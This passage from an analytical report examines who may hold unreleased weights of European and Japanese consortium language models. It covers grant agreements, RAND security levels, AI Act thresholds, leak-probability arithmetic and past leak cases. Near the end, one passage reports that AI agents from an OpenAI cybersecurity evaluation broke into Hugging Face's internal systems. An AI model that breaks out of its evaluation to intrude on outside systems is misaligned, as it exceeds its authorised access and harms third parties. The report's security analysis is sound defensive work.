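A partner's parent or sister companies may also ask for the model, unless the partners have agreed otherwise. The grant agreement requires such a company to be established in the EU or a country associated with Horizon Europe, and to need the model to exploit that partner's results. AMD, the American parent of OpenEuroLLM's partner AMD Silo AI, would not meet the location requirement if that project followed the Horizon Europe rules.

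DESCA also requires the related company to ask the owner directly and sign a written agreement. The owner may refuse if access would harm the owner's legitimate interests. Partners can limit the right to companies on an agreed list. If the related company is later sold, its access rights end.

If a partner itself is sold, it remains a party to the agreements. Beneficiaries must immediately tell the funder and one another about a change of ownership that is likely to affect the project, so the partners in EuroLLM or TrustLLM should hear about a relevant sale even if the public doesn't.

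When a partner leaves, its rights depend on how it leaves:

- A partner that goes voluntarily, with the others' consent, has access rights to results developed up to its departure. It can request access for another twelve months by default.
- A partner that the others expel for breaking the agreement loses its access rights as soon as it receives formal notice.

In both cases, the departing partner must keep giving the others access to its own results. A university that left halfway through a training run might therefore keep a right to use the checkpoints made before it left, but not the finished model.

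A partner that loses the right to use a file may not have to delete it. DESCA's duty to destroy copies comes from the confidentiality clause, so it applies only to material marked confidential, and only when the owner asks. Even then, the partner must delete copies only as far as is practically possible, and it may keep a copy if the law requires one. If an expelled partner has an unmarked checkpoint, the others can tell it to stop using the file, but no clause in the template clearly obliges it to delete its copy.

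### EuroLLM's developers and the UTTER grant

EuroLLM-22B's model card names ten developers, and the team published the model under the account of UTTER, the Horizon Europe project behind it. An organisation could have worked on the model without being a beneficiary of UTTER, for example through EuroLLM's European Research Council funding or by employing a doctoral student. Aveni and the Artefact Research Center seem the most likely to have been outside the grant, because the project's list of organisations omits them, but some of the other eight may have been too.

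The access rules apply between beneficiaries. An associated partner takes on the duties of confidentiality and proper conduct, but the beneficiaries don't have to extend to it the rules on ownership and access to results. It could therefore have to protect a checkpoint without having the right to demand one. DESCA advises projects to consider having associated partners sign the consortium agreement, and offers a separate version of the agreement for this purpose.

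Neither agreement binds a developer with no formal role in the grant. The developer may have other obligations, such as those in a separate contract with a partner, the terms of a supercomputer account or, for an individual, an employment contract. Under DESCA, a partner that involves an outsider in the project is responsible for the outsider's compliance. If a company outside the grant leaked a marked checkpoint, the owner could pursue the partner that had shared it, but might have no contractual claim against the company.

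### National money and foreign owners

The Horizon Europe rules didn't govern OpenGPT-X, which Germany's economics ministry funded. German federal funders normally expect partners in a joint project to sign a cooperation agreement, which would be the natural place for rules on the Teuken weights. The partners could have borrowed from DESCA, although its drafters warn that other kinds of project will probably have to adapt it. Fraunhofer IAIS expected partners to build on the project's technology, which suggests they had some right to use the results, but not necessarily a right to the base model's weights.

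The Digital Europe Programme funds OpenEuroLLM. The Commission uses a common model grant agreement to keep its programmes consistent, so the main articles on ownership and confidentiality are probably similar to those in its other programmes. The detailed access rules may differ because they are in a programme-specific annex.

Some EU calls for proposals also restrict foreign control, for reasons such as security or strategic autonomy. In Horizon Europe calls with such a restriction, a foreign-controlled company from an ineligible country can't act as a subcontractor or associated partner unless the funder agrees. Beneficiaries also need approval before licensing their results to third parties in ineligible countries.

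If OpenEuroLLM's call had a restriction of this kind, it didn't exclude the American-owned AMD Silo AI. The funder may have accepted safeguards, or the call may not have restricted ownership. A strict limit on licences would also fit badly with the project's purpose, since an open licence is offered to people in every country. There is little reason to withhold an open model's weights from a foreign parent company that can download them a few weeks later.

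### LLM-jp's members and users

LLM-jp's joining page sets rules on age and conduct and describes a policy of keeping discussions, processes, results and failures open. It has no clause on confidentiality, model ownership or what members must do with unreleased files. This is reasonable for most participants, because they never receive such files. The few with accounts on the training machines must be bound by something else, such as their employer's rules or the terms of the computing service.

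NII's terms for the final 172B base model are much stricter. Approved users may copy and modify the model, even for commercial purposes, but they may not pass on the original or modified weights. They may build a service on the model only if customers can't access or download the weights. A user who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model and must compensate NII for any damage.

NII had been more generous with the first preview, as the National Institute of Informatics' *LLM-jp-3 172B beta1 Terms of Use* shows.

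| | beta1 | Final base model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual permission | Required | Required |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passing on the weights | Allowed under the same terms | Forbidden |
| Passing on a modified version | Allowed under the same terms, with the changes stated | Forbidden |
| Offering a service | Allowed under the same terms | Allowed if customers can't obtain the weights |
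| Export permits | The user's responsibility | The user's responsibility |

The beta1 terms allowed an approved user to give the file to someone else if they attached the same terms, which required the recipient to get individual permission from NII. The recipient might therefore have the weights before having permission to use them. The later ban on redistribution doesn't clearly cover those copies, since each set of terms applies to its own version of the model.

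Under the export clause, users must obtain any permit that Japanese or American law requires, though the model may not need one. The final terms already forbid users to give the weights to anyone else, so the clause probably matters most when a user moves its own copy abroad, for example to a foreign server or branch office.

The terms also don't specify whether a "user" is a person or an organisation. If NII approves a university as a single user, many of its staff might be able to share one copy without this counting as redistribution. If it approves a named researcher, giving the file to a colleague could be a breach. NII's application process may settle this.

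### Do NII's terms bind the people who built the model?

The published model's terms probably don't bind the researchers who helped train it, unless they also applied as users. The terms cover people who use the model "upon agreeing" to them. These researchers had the weights before the model was published, and a contract doesn't normally bind someone who never accepted it. For the same reason, the terms probably don't bind Google or SAKURA Internet, which stored checkpoints under their own service contracts.

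NII's employees presumably have duties to the institute under their contracts. Duties are less clear for a professor at another university who led a working group, or for a student who has since joined a company. They may be neither NII employees nor users under its terms. They may have signed a separate undertaking, and intellectual property law may restrict what they can do with the file. But LLM-jp's joining conditions wouldn't stop them from keeping a copy, and its openness policy could make it harder to argue that they should have known the file was secret.

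Even if an insider later applied for the final model, its terms might not cover all the weights they already had. The terms apply to LLM-jp-3 172B as NII released it and to models that users create by modifying it. A checkpoint from 1,000 steps before the end of training is neither, although it would be almost as good as the final model.

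## Do consortium rules or the law require security for unreleased weights?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to secure the most powerful AI models, but every model these five consortia are known to have finished falls below the Act's threshold. The projects' public documents contain few rules on copying or protecting weights. Most of the publicly visible protections come from the computing centres, which apply them to all users, not only those who train language models.

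### Six controls to look for

RAND's 2024 report sorts protective measures into five security levels according to the attackers they should usually stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The report is based on interviews with about 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
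| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks by more experienced hackers |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The levels are a guide, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed on the first two but disagreed more about the higher ones, and RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since developed that level into requirements for AI data centres, citing US government standards for rooms that hold secret information. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to research know-how and identified 44 methods of attacking it.

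A university consortium would do better to start with the lowest levels of the scale. Six controls, nearly all from the first two, would help its partners know who has a model and respond if they lose it.

| Control | RAND's version | First appears at |
|---|---|---|
| List of people with access | Give access only to relevant staff, and keep track of who has it | Level 1, with tracking from level 2 |
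| Inventory of copies | Block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly; later, keep the weights in a few central places | Level 2, stricter at level 3 |
| Limits on export | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; later, allow access only through software that makes copying hard | Level 2, stricter at level 3 |
| Logging | Record which account opened the weights and when; later, store the records where nobody can edit them | Level 1, stricter at level 2 |
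| Duty to report loss | Tell the police and other relevant parties about severe or suspected breaches | Level 2 |
| Removal of access | Frequently remove permissions that people no longer need | Level 2 |

RAND wrote these measures for a single organisation, so some need adapting. Level 2 lets researchers make unrecorded copies, provided the organisation blocks or searches for copies that break its rules. An organisation normally can't search a partner's network, so a consortium needs a written inventory sooner than a single company does.

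RAND doesn't have a separate rule for people who leave. The security team is supposed to notice that they no longer need access. In a consortium, that team may never hear that a doctoral student at another university has graduated, so a specific rule makes sense. The duty to report a loss should also include telling the other partners, because they may need to check their own copies or reconsider the release.

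Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 does, but a consortium that trains on a public supercomputer would struggle to reach it. Level 3 forbids storing weights on machines that other organisations also use, and a public supercomputer serves many unrelated projects. Level 3 also forbids giving anyone direct read access to the weights. LLM-jp's tuning and evaluation scripts would break that rule because they load a model straight from a folder. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals would break it too.

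At level 3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. At least 18 people very probably had accounts on the machines that held LLM-jp's first two models, and the number is probably well above 20 for its recent ones. Some of the experts thought that weights couldn't be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

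Some of the suggested export limits also suit much larger files. One option lets approved researchers run their own code on the weights but take out only 1 GB of results a month. Stealing a model of 1 TB or more would then be very slow. But a thief could first shrink each weight from 16 bits to four, which, as RAND points out, can still leave a decent model. A 7B model would then be about 3.5 GB, and one researcher could remove it in four months. RAND recognises that these limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

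A 7B model doesn't necessarily need level 3. RAND's advice excludes models whose weights aren't critical to secure, and basic versions of the six controls would probably be enough for most consortium models.

### What the projects have published

CORDIS lists 17 public documents, datasets and tools from TrustLLM. Four could plausibly contain rules for handling checkpoints: the project handbook, the intellectual property plan and two versions of the data management plan.

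The handbook covers management procedures, tools, roles and responsibilities, so it is the most likely place for an access list or a procedure for closing accounts. The intellectual property plan should help settle who owns the model, but ownership doesn't stop other people from copying it. The data management plans may come closest to covering security. The European Commission's template for such plans includes a question about how a project will store and transfer sensitive data securely, and an instruction to consider other outputs, such as models. But a project could answer the security question for its training text without mentioning checkpoints, and it is unclear whether TrustLLM's plans cover them.

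None of the 17 descriptions on CORDIS mentions protecting model weights. This is weak evidence, because each description is only about a line long. EU projects can also keep sensitive documents off the public list, and a security procedure could well be one of them.

TrustLLM's published work on trust is mostly about the model's behaviour. It includes a dataset for measuring bias, methods for improving factual accuracy and a way to explain answers. The progress report on CORDIS also describes strong privacy safeguards for the training data. A model could do well on all of these even if dozens of people could read its weights before release.

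LLM-jp's safety work is also separate from security. Its safety group writes test questions and example answers to reduce harmful outputs, which doesn't affect who can copy the weights. LLM-jp's joining page mentions confidentiality only as a reason for Japan to have its own models, so that users can keep control of the data they enter. The page doesn't require members to protect weights, report a lost copy or delete files when they leave, but any rules for people with accounts on the training machines are probably elsewhere.

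LLM-jp's technical practices are more informative. Its numbered experiment directories come close to an inventory of the copies on its own clusters. But its shared training account on mdx would fail even RAND's level 1, which requires a separate account for each user. The administrators could compensate by recording who switched to the account and when.

Two of the projects have controlled outsiders' access more carefully than they are known to have controlled insiders' access. NII approves each user of the 172B base model, and Fraunhofer handled early requests for Teuken's base model by email. Both could therefore have a list of outside recipients, but it would not include the people who already had the files.

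The clearest evidence about EuroLLM covers only the shared model folder of one research group, DeepSPIN. Only administrators can change the folder, which protects the models from accidental damage but not from copying. The group may well store unreleased models elsewhere.

OpenEuroLLM has less to protect because it published many of Prelude's checkpoints during training. Access controls matter mainly for its unfinished instruction-tuned version and for the 32B model, if the project doesn't publish that model's checkpoints too.

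### What the computing centres provide

Computing centres already supply parts of several controls, such as the identity checks on mdx. RAND likewise points out that organisations gain various protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers.

| Control | Protection that the centre or project normally has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of people with access | A list of accounts for each allocation | Some people on the list may not need the weights |
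| Inventory of copies | At LLM-jp, numbered directories for experiments | Copies on other machines |
| Limits on export | File permissions that keep other projects out | Anyone who can read a file can usually download it |
| Logging | Records of logins | Which files each person opened or copied |
| Duty to report loss | A duty to report a stolen password or account | The loss of a copy on a partner's laptop |
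| Removal of access | Closing the person's account | Copies that the person has already taken |

The centres' strongest controls are on user accounts, and their weakest are on copying files out. Supercomputers are partly meant for producing large files that researchers then copy elsewhere, and a centre has no obvious reason to treat a checkpoint differently from the output of a climate simulation. A project that wanted to limit exports would probably have to make special arrangements with the centre.

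A project may have security rules that it hasn't published. RAND accepts that organisations can't responsibly disclose everything about their security, and a public list of people with access would help a thief choose a target. But a project could safely settle much of the uncertainty, with very little effort, by announcing that it keeps such a list, closes accounts when people leave and expects partners to report lost copies within a set time.

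### The AI Act's threshold

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of these models must assess the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of other general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, but the Act doesn't require them to secure the weights.

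The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

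A simple formula gives a good estimate of a model's training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations, for a total of about six per weight.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | How far below the threshold |
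|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM 7.8B | 7.8 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 93 times |
| Teuken-7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 40 times |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 18 times |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 18 times |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (for scale) | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |

The estimates leave out tuning and failed runs, but these are unlikely to change the result. LLM-jp trained its two failed 172B models on 0.7 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens, together as many as it used for the successful one. Adding both would double the estimate to about 4.3 × 10²⁴, which is still less than half the threshold.

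TrustLLM's 7.8B model is much closer to a lower threshold. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The model is so close to this threshold that a slightly different way of counting operations could put it on the other side.

Future models, such as the EUROPA consortium's planned model with more than 400 billion weights, could cross the higher threshold. If that model uses all its weights for every token, it would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, slightly more than EuroLLM-22B was trained on. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, it would need about 42 trillion.

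The larger models now in training at the other consortia are less likely to cross the threshold. LLM-jp-4 305B-A29B uses about 29 billion weights per token, so it would need around 57 trillion training tokens to reach it. OpenEuroLLM's 32B model would need about 52 trillion, even if it used all its weights for every token.

The special rules were not really meant for projects like these. The chairs who led drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety and security assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They thought systemic risk mainly concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon become a poor way to identify them. A large consortium model could therefore cross the threshold and still be well behind the leading commercial systems.

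Whether the Act covers unreleased weights also depends on when the duty begins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Read literally, this could exclude a checkpoint in the middle of training. But the Act's preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the risks that security should address. A duty that began only on release day would also be almost meaningless for an open model, because by then anyone could download the weights. The Act therefore probably requires a provider above the threshold to protect the model during development too, though its wording is open to dispute.

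### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out in detail how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk can protect those models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can comply with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its full text in Zacherl's unofficial online edition, *Code of Practice* (2025).

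Signatories first decide which attackers they need to stop, including insiders. For unreleased weights, they then agree to a long list of measures or to alternatives that achieve the same goals. They must, among other things:

- keep a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- set up alerts for copies to devices that they don't manage;
- encrypt the weights during transfer and, as appropriate, in storage;
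- authorise individually the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months;
- carry out background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights.

The Code covers most of the six controls and mentions RAND's report as an example of relevant guidance. For logging, it relies more on copy alerts and intrusion detection than on a record of each time someone opens the file. It has no specific rule for people who leave, so if a provider relied only on the six-monthly access check, someone who left just after one could keep access for almost six months.

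The reporting rule is much more precise. A signatory must send a first report to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Some of these measures would be awkward for a consortium. It would have to include copies on partners' servers in its register and decide whether those servers count as devices it manages. The lead university might also need other universities to run background checks on their own doctoral students. The Code allows for different circumstances, but the partners would still have to agree on who does the work.

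Most consortium models would be exempt from these measures even if they crossed the threshold. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Strong open models already exist, so only a consortium whose model was close to the best of them would lose the exemption. The exemption is in the Code, not the Act, so a provider that hadn't signed the Code couldn't automatically rely on it.

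The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a new European model could be weaker than an existing open model at programming but better at Maltese. Since the commitment is about systemic risk, abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities are probably more relevant than translation.

A signatory must protect a non-exempt model until the signatory publishes or securely deletes the weights. A consortium that trained the best open model in the world would therefore have to guard it until release day and could then stop. If it published only the tuned version, the unreleased base model might also become exempt, because the public version would usually be more capable. That would be odd if the consortium was withholding the base model for safety reasons.

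### Which partner would have to comply

The Act imposes these duties on the model's provider, normally the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model built by a consortium is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

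Linköping University coordinates TrustLLM, but AI Sweden probably trained the model on a machine in Barcelona. Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, the technical lead is at Turku, and Prelude's weights were on a machine at CINECA. If either project trained a model above the threshold, the partner responsible for its security might not have a copy of the weights, in which case it would need a contract that let it set rules for the partners that did. The confidentiality clauses in a standard consortium agreement wouldn't be enough, because they don't give the coordinator an inventory of copies or the right to inspect a partner's server.

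The rules could be even harder to enforce if the consortium itself were the provider. A research consortium is usually a set of contracts between separate organisations, not a company the Commission could fine. The Commission would presumably have to turn to the members, but it is unclear how it would divide responsibility between a university that trained the model and an industry association that never received it.

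It is uncertain who counts as the provider of EuroLLM-22B. Its model card names ten developers, and the team published it on Hugging Face under the account of the EU project UTTER. Hugging Face isn't the provider, because uploading a model to a repository doesn't transfer that role to the host. By the same reasoning, storing the weights probably doesn't make the Barcelona centre the provider. This leaves the project's coordinator, the group as a whole or perhaps whichever partner took charge of the release. Who the provider is already matters for the Act's documentation and copyright duties, even though EuroLLM-22B is far below the threshold for the security rules.

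### Privacy law and Japan's guideline

Data protection law could require security even for a small model. If someone can extract personal data from the weights, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the organisations responsible for that data to protect it appropriately. They must also report a breach to the regulator, generally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Whether these rules apply to a model depends partly on how easily it reproduces personal details from its training text.

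Japan relies more on guidance. Its 2025 AI law doesn't set penalties for developers, and the guideline the government issued under it in December 2025 isn't binding, so the government can use the guideline to encourage NII to secure LLM-jp's weights but not to require it. An enforceable duty would more likely come from NII's funding conditions, its contracts with computing services or its own staff rules.

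## How much does each extra holder add to the risk of theft or leak?

An extra holder raises the risk by roughly its own chance of losing the weights, as long as the total risk is small. If some partners are much more careless than others, who the extra holder is matters more than how many there already are. Nobody seems to have good data on how often organisations lose model weights, so any percentages have to be made up or borrowed from data on other kinds of secrets.

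### Ten organisations, 149 people or 2,700

Suppose n holders each have the same chance, p, of losing the weights in a given period, through theft or a leak. Suppose also that one holder's loss makes another's no more or less likely. Each keeps the file safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one loses it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a given organisation loses the file in a year, were 1% (an invented figure), ten organisations would have a 9.6% chance of at least one loss in a year. An eleventh would add 0.9 percentage points, slightly less than 1 because one of the first ten might have lost the file anyway.

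| Holders | Invented annual chance for each | At least one loss in a year | At least one loss in a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 organisations | 1% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 18 people | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 149 people | 0.1% | 14% | 3.7% |
| 2,700 people | 0.1% | 93% | 49% |

Halving the time before release reduces the risk as much as halving the number of holders. Ten organisations that hold the weights for three months run the same combined risk as five that hold them for six. LLM-jp released its 172B model eleven days after training ended. Over that period, the combined risk for ten organisations would be 0.3%.

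The last three rows use head counts from LLM-jp: the people who very probably had accounts for its first two models, the staff of NII's centre in July 2026, and the project's members in April 2026. The result depends almost entirely on which group one counts. The 93% is meaningless as an estimate for LLM-jp because joining the project doesn't give anyone the files. Even the count of 149 includes clerical staff.

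If ten people in an organisation can copy the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of losing them, the organisation's chance of losing them is about 1%. That figure already includes the risk from each person, so adding the individual risks to it would double the estimate.

### An estimate borrowed from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how long large groups can keep a secret. For three scandals exposed by insiders, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each was exposed, then calculated the implied chance per person.

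| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated annual chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an American internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

For 149 people, these rates give an annual risk of 0.06% to 3.6%. This sixty-fold range is too wide to be very useful, and the estimates behind it are shaky.

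For PRISM, Grimes counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved. If 300 people knew, the estimated chance of a leak per person would be a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges using upper limits for the head counts to keep the estimates low.

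Another bias works in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that a sample of exposed secrets leaves out those that people kept, so it may make people look less discreet than they are. Hagen also doubts that the three cases belong together, because the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took enormous personal risks to reveal PRISM.

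The choice of head count also limits how anyone can reuse the estimates. A risk averaged over all agency employees, including cleaners, is the wrong figure to multiply by the number of people with accounts on a training cluster.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. In some of its graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the people who knew it died. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, that a cumulative risk can't fall. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*, and the main conclusions stood because they assumed groups of constant size. Likewise, a consortium that closes half its accounts reduces the risk to its weights from then on, but it can't undo a copy that someone took last year.

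Model weights differ from secrets in other ways. Grimes later applied the corrected model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which treats leaks as "memoryless", so the chance of one stays the same however long the secret has lasted. But interest in an unreleased model probably rises as training nears its end and disappears on release day. Hagen notes that a whistle-blower may struggle to convince anyone, whereas people who download a leaked model can check it by running it.

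### Weak partners and shared weaknesses

Holders are unlikely to be equally careful. If each has its own chance of losing the weights, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose nine partners each have a 0.1% chance per year of a theft or leak, and a tenth partner has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft or leak in a year is 5.9%. Removing the tenth partner would lower it to 0.9%, while removing one of the others would lower it only to 5.8%.

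The weakest partner matters even more when a thief can choose which copy to attack. If the thief tries only the least protected copy, the other nine add nothing to the risk of theft, and an extra holder raises that risk only if its security is weaker than everyone else's. However, a larger group is more likely to include such a holder, and any holder can still leak the weights by accident.

Losses by different holders may also be linked. If ten people log in through one shared account, a stolen password is one event, and counting it as ten separate risks would overstate the danger. But each additional person who knows the password makes it more likely that someone will lose it.

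The same applies to a shared training machine. If s is the chance that someone breaks into the machine itself, and p is now each holder's separate chance of losing the weights, the total is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

If the machine holding the weights carries a 1% risk (s) and each holder's account adds 0.1% (p), both invented figures, the total risk with ten holders is 2.0%, half of it from the machine. An eleventh account would add only 0.1 percentage points. If the eleventh partner put a copy on its own server, it would also add the risk of a break-in there.

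Some weaknesses affect several projects at once. Jülich is a partner in three of the European consortia, and many developers use Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the independent evaluator METR, the agents came from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported at the time that the company was still checking whether they had reached customers' or partners' datasets. An intruder with access to the platform's private repositories could take unreleased models from several consortia, even if every partner had protected its own machines well.

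A larger group also makes a leak harder to trace. A partner with the only copy would be suspected immediately, but each of 18 people with accounts has less reason to fear discovery. An extra holder could therefore make the existing ones more careless. If an eleventh organisation raised each holder's chance of a leak from 1% to 1.1%, the total risk would rise by 1.9 percentage points, twice as much as in the simple model.

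### Why partners may do too little

A partner that loses the weights bears only part of the harm to the consortium. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses this kind of problem for computer systems and distinguishes cases by how the participants' efforts combine.

In the weakest-link case, safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. Each partner chooses its effort x to maximise

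v × P(lowest effort in the group) − c × x

where P is the chance that the weights stay safe, v is how much the partner values their safety, and c is what each unit of effort costs it. Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful partner. At best, the whole group settles at the level that suits the partner with the lowest value relative to its costs, and it may settle lower.

Suppose three partners each value the weights' safety at 1, but effort costs two of them 0.05 per unit and the third 0.20. Suppose also that P = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. The third partner stops when the chance of loss has fallen to 20%, because going further would cost it more than it gains. The other two would like to get down to 5% but can't alone. The group as a whole would do best at 10%, which the third partner would accept only if the others paid it or a rule required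 it.

The third partner could be a small language institute with no security staff, or a partner that doesn't much mind if the model comes out early. Varian shows that if all the partners had the same costs and values, there would be no shortfall in this case, however many partners there were. Adding partners with different costs makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one for which security is very expensive.

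Free riding in the strict sense occurs when safety depends on the partners' combined effort, as it might when they monitor a shared cluster. The partner that gains most relative to its costs then does all the work, but it still does too little because it ignores the benefit to the others.

Separate copies don't exactly fit either case, because each partner protects only its own copy but all partners suffer if any copy is stolen or leaked. Extending Varian's reasoning to this situation implies that even identical partners will take too few precautions. In a group of ten equal partners, each weighs the full cost of its precautions against only a tenth of the benefit.

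For the weakest-link problem, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a partner that loses the weights pays for the damage only if it fell below an agreed standard of care. Making that partner pay regardless of fault does not generally solve the problem. A consortium could write a standard of care into its agreement, but the liability cap in DESCA, the usual European template, would weaken the threat of having to pay unless the partner had been grossly negligent.

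Low spending on security may be appropriate, however, because partners have little reason to pay for strong protection if the public will soon have the same weights. A thief also has less to gain. In Varian's simple contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if its costs, relative to what it has at stake, are higher than the defender's. An approaching release lowers the stakes for both sides, so it doesn't by itself determine whether the attacker gives up.

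### One consortium or ten national projects

The alternative to a large consortium might be several smaller projects, each with its own model to protect. Suppose ten countries each train a model, and each project has two holders, the training team and the operator of the machine. That makes 20 holders in all. If the countries train one model together, there might be only two holders, or 11 if every partner takes a copy and a separate operator runs the machine. With an invented chance of 1% a year for each holder, the risks are as follows:

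| Arrangement | Holders | Chance that at least one model escapes | Chance for any particular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten national projects | 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| One consortium, a copy for every partner | 11 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| One consortium, one team and one operator | 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Pooling reduces the number of targets whenever the consortium has fewer holders than the separate projects would have in total. In this case, that is true even if every partner gets a copy. But a country that joins such a consortium faces a 10.5% chance of losing the shared model, compared with a 2.0% chance of losing its own model if it stays out.

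The shared model is also likely to be better, which is a large part of the reason for pooling. When the probabilities are small, the expected loss is roughly the number of holders multiplied by the harm from losing a model. If losing the consortium's model would do ten times as much harm as losing a national one, a consortium with two holders has the same expected loss as the national projects (2 × 10 against 20 × 1). With 11 holders, its expected loss is more than five times as high. A better model may also attract more capable thieves, which would raise p itself.

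Separate projects sometimes share a target because they store their weights at the same site. The Barcelona centre stored EuroLLM-22B's weights and probably those of TrustLLM's 7.8B model. Without a consortium, some countries might adapt a model that anyone can download instead of training their own, which would leave a thief much less to steal.

### Models that escaped through recipients

The two leaks that RAND cites both seem to have come from people with permission to use the models. Early in 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within about a week, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, apparently after getting the files through this programme. The link led to the whole package, with models of up to 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Copies then spread through file-sharing networks.

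Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the January 2024 leak of one of its models on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, VentureBeat reported. Mensch described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". It still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model of the time in most early tests by users, according to The Decoder.

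Apparently, neither leak required a break-in. Meta's researchers and Mistral's customer were more like NII's approved users than partners that train a model together, but the cases still show that one person can be enough to cause a leak. We can't estimate p from these cases without knowing how many people had the files and how many other developers shared models without a leak. Hobbyists were also eager to get these models, and would probably be less interested in a consortium's 7B model that performs worse than ones they can already download.

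A case from April 2026 involved a supplier. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the plan. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group located the model by combining that person's login details with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

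Anthropic told Euronews (2026) that it had no evidence of activity beyond the supplier's systems. The group could use the model, but nothing suggests that it copied the weights, so its members were unauthorised users of the interface rather than holders. The case is still an example of linked failures, because a breach at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another.

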